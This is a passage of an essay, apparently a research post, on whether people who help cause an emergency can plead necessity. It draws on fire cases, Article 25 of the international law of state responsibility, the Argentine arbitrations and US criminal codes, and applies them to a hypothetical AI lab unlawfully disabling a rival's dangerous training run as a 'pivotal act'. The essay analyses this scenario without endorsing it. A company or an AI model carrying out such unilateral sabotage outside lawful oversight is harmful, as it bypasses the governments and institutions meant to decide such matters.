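# Self-created emergencies and the necessity defence: can AI developers invoke necessity for dangers they helped cause?

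## Necessity and the problem of the self-created emergency

Necessity, in law and moral philosophy, is the claim that a person was right to break a rule because doing so was the only way to avert a much greater harm. A lost hiker who breaks into a locked cabin during a blizzard can plead it, and so can a ship's master who throws other people's cargo overboard to keep the ship afloat. Defendants plead necessity in criminal trials and in lawsuits over damaged property, and governments plead it against one another after breaking a treaty. Courts in many legal systems limit or refuse the plea when the person making it helped cause the emergency. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about what people may do in an emergency they helped create, and about what they should answer for afterwards.

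The disagreement now matters for companies that build advanced AI. Some people who worry about the technology think that one such company might someday have to stop another from building a system that could kill everyone, and might have to break the law to do it. The companies best placed to act are the ones that have pushed AI furthest, so they are also the most likely to have helped cause the danger. To see whether that would bar them from pleading necessity, we can assume for the sake of argument that the danger is real and the plea is otherwise sound.

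### One house for a town

On 24 December 1849, as a fire burned through San Francisco, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, blew up a house and store in its path to stop it from spreading. The owners, Pascal Surocco and others, were still carrying out their goods. They sued Geary for $65,000, and the trial court awarded them $7,500. The Supreme Court of California reversed that judgment in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853).

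Chief Justice Murray held that someone who destroys another's house in good faith and under apparent necessity, to save the buildings around it, does not owe the owner damages. Otherwise, he wrote, "one stubborn person might involve a whole city in ruin" by refusing to let the house go. The owners could not recover even for the goods they might have saved with a little more time, since waiting for people to empty their shops would too often make the demolition useless. The evidence helped Geary a good deal, because the fire reached the site within minutes and burned on past it, so the house would have been lost anyway. Murray added that a person who pulls down a building without apparent or actual necessity commits a trespass and must pay for it. A New Jersey judge in *American Print Works v Lawrence* (1847) was stricter about honest mistakes. He said that any citizen might destroy buildings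 to stop a fire, but had to answer for it if he misjudged the need.

*Surocco* was a civil suit for damages. Criminal law in the United States has a defence for the same situation, called "lesser evils" or "choice of evils". Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, explains it with nearly the same example, a person who destroys one house to keep a fire from consuming a whole town.

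Courts and lawmakers word the conditions of the plea differently, but three recur. The danger must be grave and imminent, and Geary's was a few minutes away. There must be no less harmful way to avert it, so Geary would not have been justified in using gunpowder if a line of men with buckets could have held the fire at the street. The act must also do less harm than it averts, which is easy to judge when one doomed house is weighed against a district but much harder when the harms are of different kinds. A judgment on the Nova Scotia Courts website, for instance, lists a direct and imminent peril and the absence of any reasonable lawful alternative among the conditions. Under that judgment, once the accused has put forward enough evidence to raise the plea, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

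The usual text on necessity between states is Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a set of rules that the United Nations' International Law Commission published in 2001. According to Sloane's *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (2012), a state must show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and that the act did not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it wronged.

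None of these conditions concerns how the danger arose. A fire is just as close to the town, and just as hard to stop, no matter who lit it. The origin of the emergency therefore matters only if a separate rule makes it relevant. Article 25 contains such a rule in another paragraph, which bars the plea if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

### When the rescuer lit the fire

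Nothing in the judgment connects Geary with the start of the San Francisco fire. Suppose he had started it.

Robinson describes a man driving a camper whose defective muffler starts a forest fire. To limit the damage, the man burns a strip of land as a firebreak, and the prosecutor charges him with arson for burning it. When Robinson wrote, some American states would have denied the man a lesser-evils defence because he had played a part in causing the need for the firebreak, even though he was not at fault. At the other extreme, Robinson's "grand schemer" wants to burn his enemy's farm. He sets a fire that threatens a nearby town, then burns the farm as a firebreak and claims that he had to.

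The people in the fire's path need the firebreak equally badly whichever of these men lights it. Yet hardly anyone wants the schemer to go unpunished or the unlucky camper to go to prison for arson. Robinson adds a second person, who had nothing to do with the original fire but helps the man who caused it burn the same crop. If causing the emergency rules out the necessity defence, the man who caused the fire commits arson while his helper acts lawfully to save the town, though both do the same thing for the same benefit.

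Part of the difficulty is that several different ideas are at work, and people run them together.

Justification and excuse are two ways of escaping condemnation. A justified act was permissible, whereas an excused act was wrong but others blame the person less for it, or not at all. In Robinson's account, an act is justified when it breaks a rule but its benefit outweighs the harm. Excuse depends on the state of the person. A court may excuse someone who commits a crime because of a threat that no reasonable person could have resisted, even though he did net harm, because he could not sufficiently control what he did.

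Necessity, in the sense at issue in the fire case, is a justification, though some courts treat it otherwise. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Perka v The Queen* (1984), Justice Dickson held that necessity in Canadian criminal law is an excuse for conduct that remains wrong but that the accused had no realistic choice about. The distinction matters to the owner of the field, who should stand aside if burning it is justified but has a less obvious reason to do so if it is a wrong that a court will later excuse.

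Fault covers intention, recklessness and negligence. The grand schemer starts his fire intentionally. A driver who knows that his muffler throws sparks but drives through dry woods anyway is reckless, because he knowingly takes an unreasonable risk. A driver who fails to notice sparks that he should have noticed is negligent. The camper in Robinson's first case caused the fire but may not have been at fault in any of these ways, so a person can contribute to an emergency without being at fault for it. Fault must also relate to a particular fact or result. Robinson points out that a careless driver may have been careless about having a bad muffler, about its throwing a spark, about the spark starting a forest fire, or about all of that happening in such a way that someone would have to burn a field to save a town. A driver can easily be negligent about the muffler without being negligent about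 the danger to the town.

Forfeiture is the loss of a right or defence through one's own earlier conduct. In many American states, for example, someone who provokes another person into attacking him, as a pretext for hurting the attacker, cannot then plead self-defence. Forfeiture differs from never having had the defence, because it arises only when the plea is otherwise good. If the camper burned the field when he could have called the fire brigade in time, he fails the condition about lesser means, as anyone would, and his earlier conduct with the muffler is irrelevant.

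Under a contribution bar, the bluntest form of forfeiture, nobody who contributed to the emergency may plead necessity, even if they were not at fault. As worded, the last paragraph of Article 25 is a contribution bar.

### Lab A and Lab B

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Decisive action is action that stops a rival's AI project without its consent. Its most ambitious form would be a pivotal act, a single action, usually by one AI project, meant to end the period in which anyone could build a catastrophic AI system. A reference page on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss how to make advanced AI safe, defines the term more broadly as any action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". According to the page, "pivotal" at first also covered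 catastrophes on that scale, but by late 2021 researchers were using it for good events that decisively settle a win or drastically raise its probability. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* defines a pivotal act as a single, large act sufficient to turn humanity off a dangerous path, and argues for spreading the work over many people and institutions instead. Stopping one rival would be decisive action but usually not a pivotal act, because other rivals could still build a catastrophic system.

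To test the idea, suppose that Lab A, a frontier developer, has raced for years against its competitors. It now has strong evidence that one of them, Lab B, will soon start a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) that endangers everyone. Lab A could disable B's project, but doing so would be unlawful. The method makes no difference to the question.

Suppose the other conditions for necessity are met. The evidence is right, the run will start too soon for anyone to wait, Lab B has refused to stop, and no government will step in before the run begins. Lab B's loss is also small compared with what everyone else keeps. Lab A's plea would then look about as good as Geary's if the lab had entered the industry last week, but its years of racing count against it.

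The fire analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, the house Geary blew up was a harmless building in a bad spot, whereas B's project is itself the source of the danger. Lab A therefore seems closer to someone who stops an arsonist than to someone who burns a bystander's field, which should help its plea. Second, the muffler's role is undisputed, but Lab A's is open to long argument. Lab A did not start B's training run, but it may have shown B what was possible, scared B into hurrying, or made no difference.

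### The forfeiture argument

A critic of Lab A could put the case against it like this:

1. Whoever contributed to an emergency may not plead necessity in it.
2. Frontier developers contributed to the AI emergency.
3. So frontier developers may not plead necessity for action against rivals.

The case of the grand schemer best supports premise 1. He arranged the whole emergency in order to have a justification, and it seems absurd to give it to him. Lab A is no schemer, but a suspicious critic will see a similarity in a company that spends years making a technology more dangerous, profits from doing so, and then cites the danger to justify knocking out a competitor. Even someone who thinks Lab A is sincere may not want companies to learn that they can gain special permissions by creating a hazard.

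Most of the trouble in the argument is with premise 1.

- Robinson and, later, Alexander (2013), in *Causing the Conditions of One’s Defense*, favour a two-act analysis, which means judging the creation of the emergency and the response to it separately, each by what the actor knew and intended at the time, so that the schemer answers for lighting the fire and keeps his justification for the firebreak.
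- Robinson also warns that a fire-starter who knows he has lost the plea has less reason to save the town.
- As a general rule premise 1 is too broad, because it takes in the blameless camper, and many criminal codes restrict the plea only for people who were at fault.
- Canada's highest court did not accept it even for criminals: in *Perka*, the crew of a ship smuggling marijuana to Alaska had put ashore in Canada in bad weather, and the Supreme Court of Canada held that they could raise necessity even if their voyage had been illegal.
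- The legal rule closest to it, the one in Article 25, governs states, and Lab A is a company.

Premise 2 sounds like plain history, but "contributed" has to carry a lot.

- What threatens everyone is B's training run, and having advanced AI in general may not amount to having contributed to that run.
- Many companies, governments and researchers had a hand in the state of the field, and Lab A's share may be too small to cost it anything.
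- Lab A may appeal to replaceability, the claim that its contribution made little difference because others would have done the same.

Even a reader who accepts both premises can object to how much the critic wants from the conclusion.

- Losing the plea settles what Lab A can say in its own defence afterwards, and it may still have been right to act, because the people it would save have forfeited nothing.
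- Someone who creates a danger may have a duty to avert it, as Alexander thinks is arguably true of a woman who blows up a dam and can still turn the flood away from a town, and it would be odd for the same history to impose the duty and also forbid its performance.
- The critic may not need forfeiture at all, because a lab that is still racing has a lawful step open to it, which is to stop its own part in the race before it touches anyone else's.

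## Contribution: the rule between states

The lawyers who drafted the contribution bar in Article 25 worded it more strictly than they explained it. Arbitrators who later applied it to the same economic crisis disagreed about whether the state had lost the right to plead necessity.

The Articles on State Responsibility cover what follows when a state breaks an obligation to another state. They list six circumstances in which the breach is not wrongful: consent, self-defence, countermeasures (peaceful retaliation against a state that broke the law first), force majeure, distress and necessity. The International Law Commission (2007) published them with a commentary on each article, which judges and arbitrators often rely on. The articles are not a treaty, but in 1997 the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, accepted that the Commission's conditions for necessity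 reflect customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice.

A state that pleads necessity chooses to breach an obligation to another state that may have done nothing wrong. In self-defence and countermeasures the other state acted first, and in force majeure there is no real choice. Necessity is therefore easy to abuse. The Commission's classic example of abuse is Germany's occupation of Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914, which the German Chancellor defended in parliament by saying that necessity knows no law.

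### What a state has to show

In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground on rocks off Cornwall, outside British waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. After several attempts to deal with the spill failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. Britain gave no legal justification and no state protested, but the Commission discusses the incident as an instance of necessity.

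Article 25 is worded negatively. A state may not invoke necessity unless it meets every condition, and it is not the sole judge of whether it has done so.

The Commission declined to list the essential interests that a state may protect, because what counts as essential depends on the circumstances. Its examples include the environment, the survival of the state and the safety of civilians. A state may also protect an essential interest of the international community as a whole.

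The state must establish the peril objectively, since fearing that it may exist is not enough. Some uncertainty about the future is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger. The International Court of Justice has accepted that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable.

Under the "only way" condition, a state cannot plead necessity if it has another lawful way to protect the interest, even one that costs more or is less convenient. Such ways include working with other states or through an international organisation. The plea does not cover anything the state does beyond what the emergency strictly requires.

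A state invoking necessity must not seriously impair an essential interest of the wronged state or of the international community. The Commission calls for a reasonable weighing of all the interests involved, because the acting state will naturally give its own more weight.

Paragraph 2 rules out the plea "in any case" in two situations. The first is where the broken obligation itself excludes necessity, as some conventions on armed conflict do because states wrote them for emergencies. The second, in 2(b), is where the state contributed to the emergency.

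In the Commission's account, Britain had no part in the grounding of the *Torrey Canyon*. If a British pilot had steered the tanker onto the rocks, Britain would also have had to address paragraph 2(b).

### "Contributed" and "due"

As worded, that paragraph has no threshold, so even a trivial contribution would bar a state from pleading necessity. The Commission softened it in paragraph 20 of the commentary, which requires the contribution to be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". The Commission did not say how to measure a contribution, or whether an innocent one counts.

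The neighbouring articles on force majeure and distress use a different formula. Force majeure, in Article 23, covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to keep the obligation. A typical example is a storm that blows a military aircraft into foreign airspace. Distress, in Article 24, covers an official such as a ship's captain who could keep the obligation, but would then have no reasonable way to save his own life or the lives of people in his care. A state loses either plea only if the situation is "due, either alone or in combination with other factors, to the conduct" of that state.

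The Commission explained that under Article 23 a state does not lose the plea merely because it contributed to the impossibility. It keeps the plea if it contributed unwittingly, through something it did in good faith but might in hindsight have done differently, and if this did not make the event any less unforeseen. On distress, the Commission conceded that the state will often have contributed, at least indirectly, but said that life-saving measures should nevertheless have priority. The one reason it gave for the harsher wording on necessity was that necessity "needs to be more narrowly confined".

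It is hard to say how much harsher the necessity rule is in practice. The Commission softened it with the word "substantial", but it also wrote that a state loses force majeure only if its role was "substantial". The clearest remaining difference is that the commentary on force majeure makes an allowance for good faith, to which the commentary on distress refers back, while the commentary on necessity makes none. A strict reader will take the omission as deliberate, but the Commission gave the point only one short paragraph and may equally not have thought about blameless contributions at all.

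The Commission's reason for being lenient about distress also fits poorly with its strictness about necessity. Distress applies only where an official saves himself or people with whom he has a special relationship, such as passengers, and wider emergencies come under necessity. So a captain whose earlier conduct played some part in his ship's trouble may still shelter in foreign waters to save a crew of twenty, but a government that tries to save a million people from a disaster in which it played a similar part has to meet the more categorical rule on necessity. If saving lives has priority over the question of who helped to cause the danger, it is not obvious why it should lose that priority when more lives are at stake. The Commission would presumably answer that a sinking ship is hard to fake, while governments can describe almost anything as a necessity.

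Under Article 23(2)(b), a state also cannot plead force majeure if it has assumed the risk of the situation, whether in the terms of the obligation, by its conduct or by a declaration. For example, a state that promised to deliver water even in a drought could not plead the drought. The Commission added that the state must accept the risk unequivocally and direct that acceptance towards those to whom it owes the obligation. Article 25 has no such exclusion, so a tribunal that wants to hold a state to a risk it knowingly ran has to rely on the word "contributed".

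The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has a narrower rule. A party may not end a treaty on the ground that performance has become impossible if the impossibility results from its own breach of an obligation to another party. The Commission cited that rule as the analogy for its exclusion in Article 23. But it dropped the reference to a breach, and under both Article 23 and Article 25, conduct that was lawful at the time can count against the state.

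### The dams on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build hydroelectric dams on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo in what is now Slovakia and at Nagymaros in Hungary. In 1989 Hungary suspended work on its part of the project, citing danger to the environment, and later abandoned it. The International Court of Justice decided the resulting case between Hungary and Slovakia, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, in 1997.

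The Court accepted that necessity exists in international law but rejected Hungary's reliance on it. It was not convinced that suspending and abandoning the works was Hungary's only option, given how much work and money had already gone into the project and the chance of fixing the problems in other ways. It also held that Hungary could not rely on the alleged emergency because it had "helped, by act or omission to bring about" that situation.

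*The Impossibility of Noncontribution* (Diamond, 2021) sets out the facts on which the Court based that conclusion. Both countries knew about the environmental risks when they concluded the treaty in 1977, and Hungary had sped up the works shortly before abandoning them. The Court thought that a state with that record could not then object that carrying out the treaty would have serious environmental consequences.

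It is odd to count concluding the treaty as a contribution. Every state that breaks a treaty agreed to it first, so if agreement were enough, no state could ever plead necessity where performing the treaty is itself the danger. The Court's point is more plausible if the two facts are read together, because Hungary knew of the risk, accepted it, and then went ahead faster. That comes close to the assumption of risk that the Commission wrote into Article 23 and left out of Article 25. The critic makes roughly the same objection to Lab A, which kept racing although it knew the technology was dangerous.

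Diamond objects that the Court never tied these facts to any standard. Its phrase about acts and omissions is vague, and it inferred what Hungary had understood in 1977 although Hungary disputed this. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported that the planners did not properly consider the environmental effects during design and construction. The objection seems right. Because the plea failed on the "only way" condition anyway, the Court could leave open how large a contribution has to be and whether a state that could not have known better would also lose. The words "by act or omission" support the view that any causal role is enough, while the Court's reliance on what Hungary knew supports the view that fault is required.

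### Argentina's crisis, judged several times

The richest case law on contribution comes from Argentina's economic crisis of 2001–2002. Argentina had fixed its peso to the US dollar in the 1990s. In late 2001, after several years of recession, savers withdrew money from the banks on a massive scale. On 1 December the government restricted withdrawals and barred transfers abroad. Dozens of people died in demonstrations that month, the president resigned on 20 December, and the country had five presidents in less than ten days. Argentina defaulted on its debts, and in January 2002 an emergency law ended the fixed exchange rate and converted dollar contracts into pesos.

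That ruined the plans of foreign companies that had relied on dollar prices when they invested in Argentine gas and water. Many of them could sue under investment treaties, in which two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and let them take complaints to arbitration. Martinez, in *Understanding the Debate over Necessity*, counted 49 claims against Argentina at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), many of them over the emergency measures. Argentina repeatedly pleaded necessity, so different arbitrators had to decide whether the same country had contributed to the same crisis.

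Diamond finds only two tribunals that ruled in Argentina's favour on contribution. In *LG&E* (2006), the arbitrators said there was "no serious evidence in the record" of a contribution by Argentina, without explaining further. Diamond notes that they had placed the burden of proof on the investors, whereas the Commission places it on the state pleading necessity. Because the investors had to prove contribution, the lack of evidence favoured Argentina, so *LG&E* is little help in defining "contributed".

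*Urbaser* (2016) is more useful. The arbitrators required either that the state had worked towards the emergency or that it "must have known" its policies would lead to it. They accepted that several years of policy had left Argentina vulnerable, but found no causal link between that conduct and the emergency. Investment decisions made before the crisis did not suggest that anyone could have recognised a threat of that size.

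Most of the others went against Argentina. The arbitrators in *CMS* (2005) rejected the plea, and a committee that reviewed their award criticised them for confusing the necessity defence with a separate emergency clause in the investment treaty between Argentina and the United States. In *National Grid* (2008), the arbitrators accepted that the crisis had both internal and external causes, but stressed the internal ones. They said Argentina's policies had "created a fertile ground for the crisis to develop" and that its conduct once the crisis had begun made matters worse.

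The fullest reasoning on that side is in ICSID's *Impregilo S.p.A. v. Argentine Republic* (2011). Impregilo, an Italian construction company, led a group that won a thirty-year concession in 1999 to supply water and sewerage to seven municipalities in the province of Buenos Aires. After the emergency law, the province was reluctant to renegotiate the terms, and in 2006 it ended the concession. The tribunal found that Argentina had treated the investment unfairly, and it then considered the necessity defence.

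The tribunal agreed that a grave and imminent peril had threatened Argentina's economic and social stability, and that the measures had not seriously impaired any essential interest of Italy or of the international community. But it rejected the necessity plea because Argentina had contributed to the situation, so it saw no need to decide whether the measures were the only way out.

The arbitrators decided that a state can contribute to an emergency without intending or planning it, through "well-intended but ill-conceived policies". Requiring intent, they argued, would force tribunals to ascribe underhand motives to a series of governments. They conceded that events in Mexico, South-East Asia and Russia had hurt Argentina. But for years the central government had failed to control its own spending and that of the provinces, and its labour and trade policies did not fit a fixed exchange rate.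 The resulting debt and rigidity left the country unable to absorb shocks from abroad.

The argument about motives does not fully support the tribunal's conclusion. It is a good reason not to require a deliberate plot, but a government can also be reckless or negligent, and a tribunal can find negligence without accusing it of bad motives. "Ill-conceived" might mean that a careful government would have known better at the time, or only that the policy turned out badly. A few paragraphs earlier, the tribunal had noted that experts had studied at length whether Argentina could have managed its finances more successfully, and that the answer was still inconclusive. If nobody can say what a better policy would have been, it is hard to call the actual one negligent. The decision makes more sense if the tribunal was asking only whether the policies had helped to cause the crisis.

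One of the three arbitrators, Brigitte Stern, disagreed on this point. She thought tribunals should not lightly assume that a state contributed to an economic crisis, and she found no strong and convincing evidence that Argentina's contribution was substantial. She still joined the others in finding Argentina liable, because the unfair treatment had continued after the crisis was over. Argentina had to pay about 21.3 million dollars plus interest.

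### Any causal link, or only fault?

The closest examination of the word "contributed" is by a committee in the Enron case, which declined to define it. Enron, the American energy company, had invested in an Argentine gas transport company, and in 2007 an ICSID tribunal ruled in its favour. The tribunal rejected Argentina's necessity plea, partly because it found that the State had contributed substantially to the crisis. Each side blamed different factors, and the tribunal said the truth lay somewhere in between. It said problems had built up for a decade under more than one administration, "but still the State must answer as a whole".

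Argentina asked for annulment, a limited review in which a committee of three considers only whether the arbitrators made certain basic errors, such as failing to apply the governing law or to give reasons, and not whether their decision was right. The result was ICSID's *Decision on the Application for Annulment of the Argentine Republic* (2010).

The committee began with the most literal reading, under which any causal link defeats the plea, however small the contribution and whether or not the state was to blame or could have foreseen that its conduct would help produce an emergency. The Enron tribunal did not seem to have read the rule that way, because it had described paragraph 2(b) as expressing the general principle that nobody may take legal advantage of his own fault. On that view, the state's conduct must have been faulty in some way.

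The committee asked whether the state must have intended to bring about the emergency, or whether recklessness, negligence or some even lesser degree of fault was enough. The tribunal had not said. It had taken the evidence of an economist, Sebastián Edwards, who wrote that external shocks played a minor part compared with Argentina's "own misguided policies", and had concluded directly from this that Argentina had contributed.

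The committee held that this left out a step. A tribunal has to find the facts, then settle what the legal test requires and apply it to those facts, and only then conclude whether the state contributed. An economist may well think a misguided policy made a crisis worse even though the state did not "contribute" in the sense that rules out the plea. The tribunal had to apply the law even though neither side seemed to have argued about the definition. The committee annulled the finding on contribution. It had similar objections to the tribunal's treatment of the "only way" condition, and it ultimately also annulled the findings that Argentina had broken the treaty and the award of damages.

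It did not choose a reading, because that was not its job. The *Impregilo* tribunal took up that list of questions the following year and relied on a later opinion by the same economist. This time the arbitrators stated a test before applying it, though the test was not very clear.

The readings give different results for Robinson's fire-starters. If any causal link is enough, the blameless camper, the careless driver and the grand schemer all lose the plea. The Commission's threshold does not help the camper, because it measures how substantially someone contributed to the emergency, regardless of fault, and his muffler started the whole fire. If the rule requires at least negligence about the emergency, the camper keeps the plea and the careless driver may lose it, depending on what he should have foreseen. If the rule requires intention, only the schemer loses the plea.

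The threshold matters more where many parties each contribute a little. If a country responsible for a large share of past greenhouse gas emissions tried to cool the planet by geoengineering and pleaded necessity, it would have to argue about whether its share was substantial. A small deliberate contribution might count as merely incidental, while a large innocent one would not.

The fault reading seems to me better than the purely causal one, though no court has settled the matter. If the rule exists to stop a state from profiting from its own wrong, it should not apply to a state that did no wrong. The causal reading would also leave little room for the plea, at least in economic crises, since hardly any government can show that its policies had no effect on its own economy. There is still a fair case for the causal reading. The drafters wrote "contributed" and deliberately made the rule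 more categorical than the neighbouring ones. States also outlive their governments, and it is awkward to ask whether a country was negligent when several rival administrations made its policy over ten years.

### Judging with hindsight

A fault reading must also settle the point in time from which to judge what the state should have known. In *Necessity 20 Years On*, Paddeu and Waibel (2021) criticise tribunals for judging emergencies with hindsight rather than from the position of the state that had to act. They add that states often cannot meet the standard of proof for a grave and imminent peril when the danger is uncertain, and that the "only way" condition is unrealistic for pandemics and financial crises. As a result, the plea has not worked as a safety valve, and states have begun to write their own exceptions into investment treaties.

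Hindsight distorts judgments about contribution in the same way, though contribution is not among their three complaints. A policy that ended in disaster looks like both a cause of the disaster and a foolish choice. The ICSID committee in the Enron case raised the problem in connection with the "only way" condition. It imagined a government choosing between a measure that breaks a treaty but has a 90 per cent chance of being 90 per cent effective, and a lawful one that has a 50 per cent chance of being 60 per cent effective. The committee asked whether the treaty-breaking option could still count as the only way. It also asked whether arbitrators should use everything they know by the date of the award, or only what a reasonable decision-maker could have known at the time. *Urbaser* and *Impregilo* differ on much the same question about contribution.

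Writing about the COVID-19 pandemic in *The International Law Gaze*, Alvarez-Jimenez considers which government mistakes should count as contribution. In his view, a government that reacted slowly to an unknown virus has not contributed, but one that kept denying the danger despite the evidence may have. For policies that rest on disputed science, he considers two tests. The more generous one, drawn from world health and trade rules, requires only that the policy have some scientific basis, even a minority view. The stricter one, drawn from a report on Argentina by the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office, requires that the chance of success was high enough at the time to justify the risk. He prefers the stricter test because Article 25 is an exception. He would therefore allow a government to back a theory that turns out to be wrong, so long as it changes course soon after the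 theory has clearly failed.

This is a sensible way to fill the gap, since it puts the blame on persisting in a known error and allows for honest mistakes. Hungary, which sped up the works on the Danube, would probably still fail the test. Argentina's case would depend on when its governments should have seen that the fixed exchange rate could not last.

Alvarez-Jimenez also argues that private conduct does not in principle count as the state's contribution, because a state is not generally responsible for what private people do. A government whose companies had raced to build dangerous AI might make the same argument. But the International Court of Justice referred to omissions as well as acts, so critics could answer that the government contributed by failing to regulate those companies.

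Diamond is more pessimistic. He thinks the rule itself is unsound because a pandemic makes the condition practically impossible to satisfy. Almost every state will have done something that helped the disease spread or left its people less protected, and tribunals treat the issue as all or nothing. The Commission's threshold was meant to prevent this, and it might under a test like Alvarez-Jimenez's, but the Argentine awards give Diamond reason to doubt that arbitrators will apply it that way.

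### Companies and the use of force

Lab A is a company, so it could not plead necessity under Article 25 for disabling Lab B's project, and the bar on contribution in paragraph 2(b) would not apply to it. It would have to answer under national law. Its conduct would come under the articles only if it counted as the conduct of a state, for instance because a government had directed or controlled the operation or later adopted it as its own.

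A government that acted itself would face limits even if it had no part in causing the emergency. Under Article 26, none of the six circumstances precluding wrongfulness can justify breaching a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart. The Commission's list of these norms includes the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination, crimes against humanity and torture, and the right to self-determination.

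The use of force has its own body of law, and in paragraph 21 of the commentary the Commission said that Article 25 does not cover conduct that other rules already regulate. It left open whether a state may use force abroad for humanitarian reasons without United Nations authority, but it did not allow a state to defend such force by pleading necessity. In 1837 British forces entered the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship carrying men and supplies to rebels in Canada, and Britain defended the raid as necessary. The Commission treats the incident as a real case of necessity, but notes that the law on force was quite different then. Today a state that bombed a foreign data centre to stop a training run would have to justify the attack under the law on force. If it used sabotage that fell short of force, it could still plead necessity under Article 25, but it would have to explain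 its own part in the danger.

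## Fault: the rule in criminal law

In criminal law, the limit on necessity usually depends on fault, whereas Article 25(2)(b) bars a state that contributed to the emergency from invoking necessity, without mentioning fault. Most of the codes and courts that limit the defence put less weight on whether the accused helped to cause the emergency than on whether he was careless, reckless or worse in doing so. They differ on how much fault is needed to lose the defence, and on whether he then loses it for every charge or only for some.

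Suppose a builder towing a digger through dry farmland parks in long grass, next to a fire-risk sign that he fails to notice. His hot exhaust sets the grass alight, and the wind pushes the fire towards a village. A stranger's barn stands in between, with nobody inside but full of hay, and if it catches fire, the houses behind it will burn. No fire engine can arrive in time. The builder uses the digger to knock the barn down and bury the hay, and the fire dies out on bare soil.

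He was negligent about the fire, because he should have noticed the risk, and he destroyed the barn knowingly. A prosecutor could charge him for starting the fire, and necessity would be no defence, since there was no emergency when he parked. The harder charge is intentionally destroying the barn. If his plea on that charge meets every other condition, only his part in starting the fire can defeat it.

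### New York: any fault

New York's legislature made lack of fault part of the definition of the defence. Section 35.05(2) of the state's Penal Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Justification; generally* (2014), justifies an emergency measure if it is necessary to avoid an imminent injury that clearly outweighs the harm the broken law exists to prevent. The injury must also arise from a situation "occasioned or developed through no fault of the actor".

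The section does not define fault. Fault is not one of the four states of mind by which New York grades most crimes (intention, knowledge, recklessness and criminal negligence), so a judge could count carelessness too slight to be criminal. The section also leaves unclear which event the fault must relate to, a difficulty raised earlier by Robinson's camper. The builder can argue that he was at fault for parking in the grass but not for the whole situation, in which a barn full of hay happened to stand between a fire and a village. But "occasioned or developed" is broad, and a judge who thinks he carelessly started the fire will probably think he occasioned what followed.

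A defendant who was at fault can lose the emergency defence before the jury considers it. In Counsel Stack's *People v. Lemmo*, a short appeal ruling, a man who had fled from the police wanted the jury to hear the defence. The judges took his own explanation of his flight in the light most favourable to him and still found no reasonable view of the evidence on which he was free of fault. The ruling shows little about how courts treat careless defendants, because running from the police is a deliberate act. Under section 35.05, the trial judge first rules whether the facts claimed would amount to a defence at all. If the judge lets the plea through, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was not justified, according to the model charge in Law of Self Defense's *New York Criminal Jury Instructions & Model Colloquies*.

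If the builder's necessity defence fails, he has no other defence to the charge. He meant to destroy the barn, and in New York intentional damage worth more than $1,500 is a felony. He would be guilty of the same offence as a man who flattened the barn out of spite, although a judge could sentence him more lightly.

When Robinson surveyed American statutes in 1985, Delaware and Missouri, like New York, required that the situation arise through no fault of the actor, and Illinois required the actor to be "without blame". Colorado went further and protected the actor only if the situation arose through "no conduct of the actor". That is the nearest American equivalent to Article 25's wording, and under it the builder would lose the defence even if there had been no sign and no sensible person would have worried about the grass.

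### The Model Penal Code: fault that has to match the charge

The best-known alternative is in the *Model Penal Code* (official text 1985), which the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, adopted in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Section 3.02(1) justifies conduct that the actor believes necessary to avoid a harm greater than the one the law against that conduct seeks to prevent. If the actor was reckless or negligent in bringing the situation about, section 3.02(2) makes the defence "unavailable in a prosecution for any offense for which recklessness or negligence" is enough to convict.

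A court applying this rule compares the accused's fault in creating the emergency with the least blameworthy state of mind sufficient for the offence charged. He loses the defence only if his fault reaches that minimum. Under the definitions in UMKC School of Law's extracts from the *Model Penal Code*, both recklessness and negligence require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so an ordinary lapse of attention is not even negligence.

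Suppose missing the sign was bad enough to make the builder negligent. Under the Code, knocking down another person's barn with a digger is criminal mischief only if done purposely or recklessly, so the negligent builder keeps the defence. Since the village was worth far more than the barn, the court should acquit him.

This is the only difference from New York, where his carelessness removes the defence and his intention to destroy the barn then makes him guilty of an intentional crime. According to the commentary that Robinson quotes, the Code's drafters wanted to stop courts from convicting someone of a purposeful offence when he was only reckless or negligent. They treated mistakes in the same way. Someone who kills because he negligently believes he must do so to save his own life is liable for a negligent killing, even though he killed on purpose.

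The Code's rule still allows a court to convict the builder of carelessly causing the fire, if a statute makes negligence enough for the offence. Many legislatures have created such offences. For example, the Missouri statute in Justia's *Negligent burning or exploding* (2022) covers anyone who, with criminal negligence, damages another's property or woodland by starting a fire.

The graded rule can produce odd results, though. If the builder had burned the barn instead of knocking it down, he would lose the defence to criminal mischief, because negligence is enough for that offence under the Code when the damage is caused by fire or explosives. Yet he would keep the defence to arson, which requires a purpose to destroy the building. It is hard to see why the method of destruction should matter so much when his real fault was parking in the wrong place.

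The rule is also much harder on recklessness than on negligence. If the builder had read and understood the sign but parked there anyway, he would lose the defence for the barn, because criminal mischief can be committed recklessly. He would also lose it for many other ordinary crimes, because under section 2.02(3) recklessness is enough whenever the definition of an offence names no state of mind. This matters for frontier developers, whose critics accuse them of running a risk they knew about.

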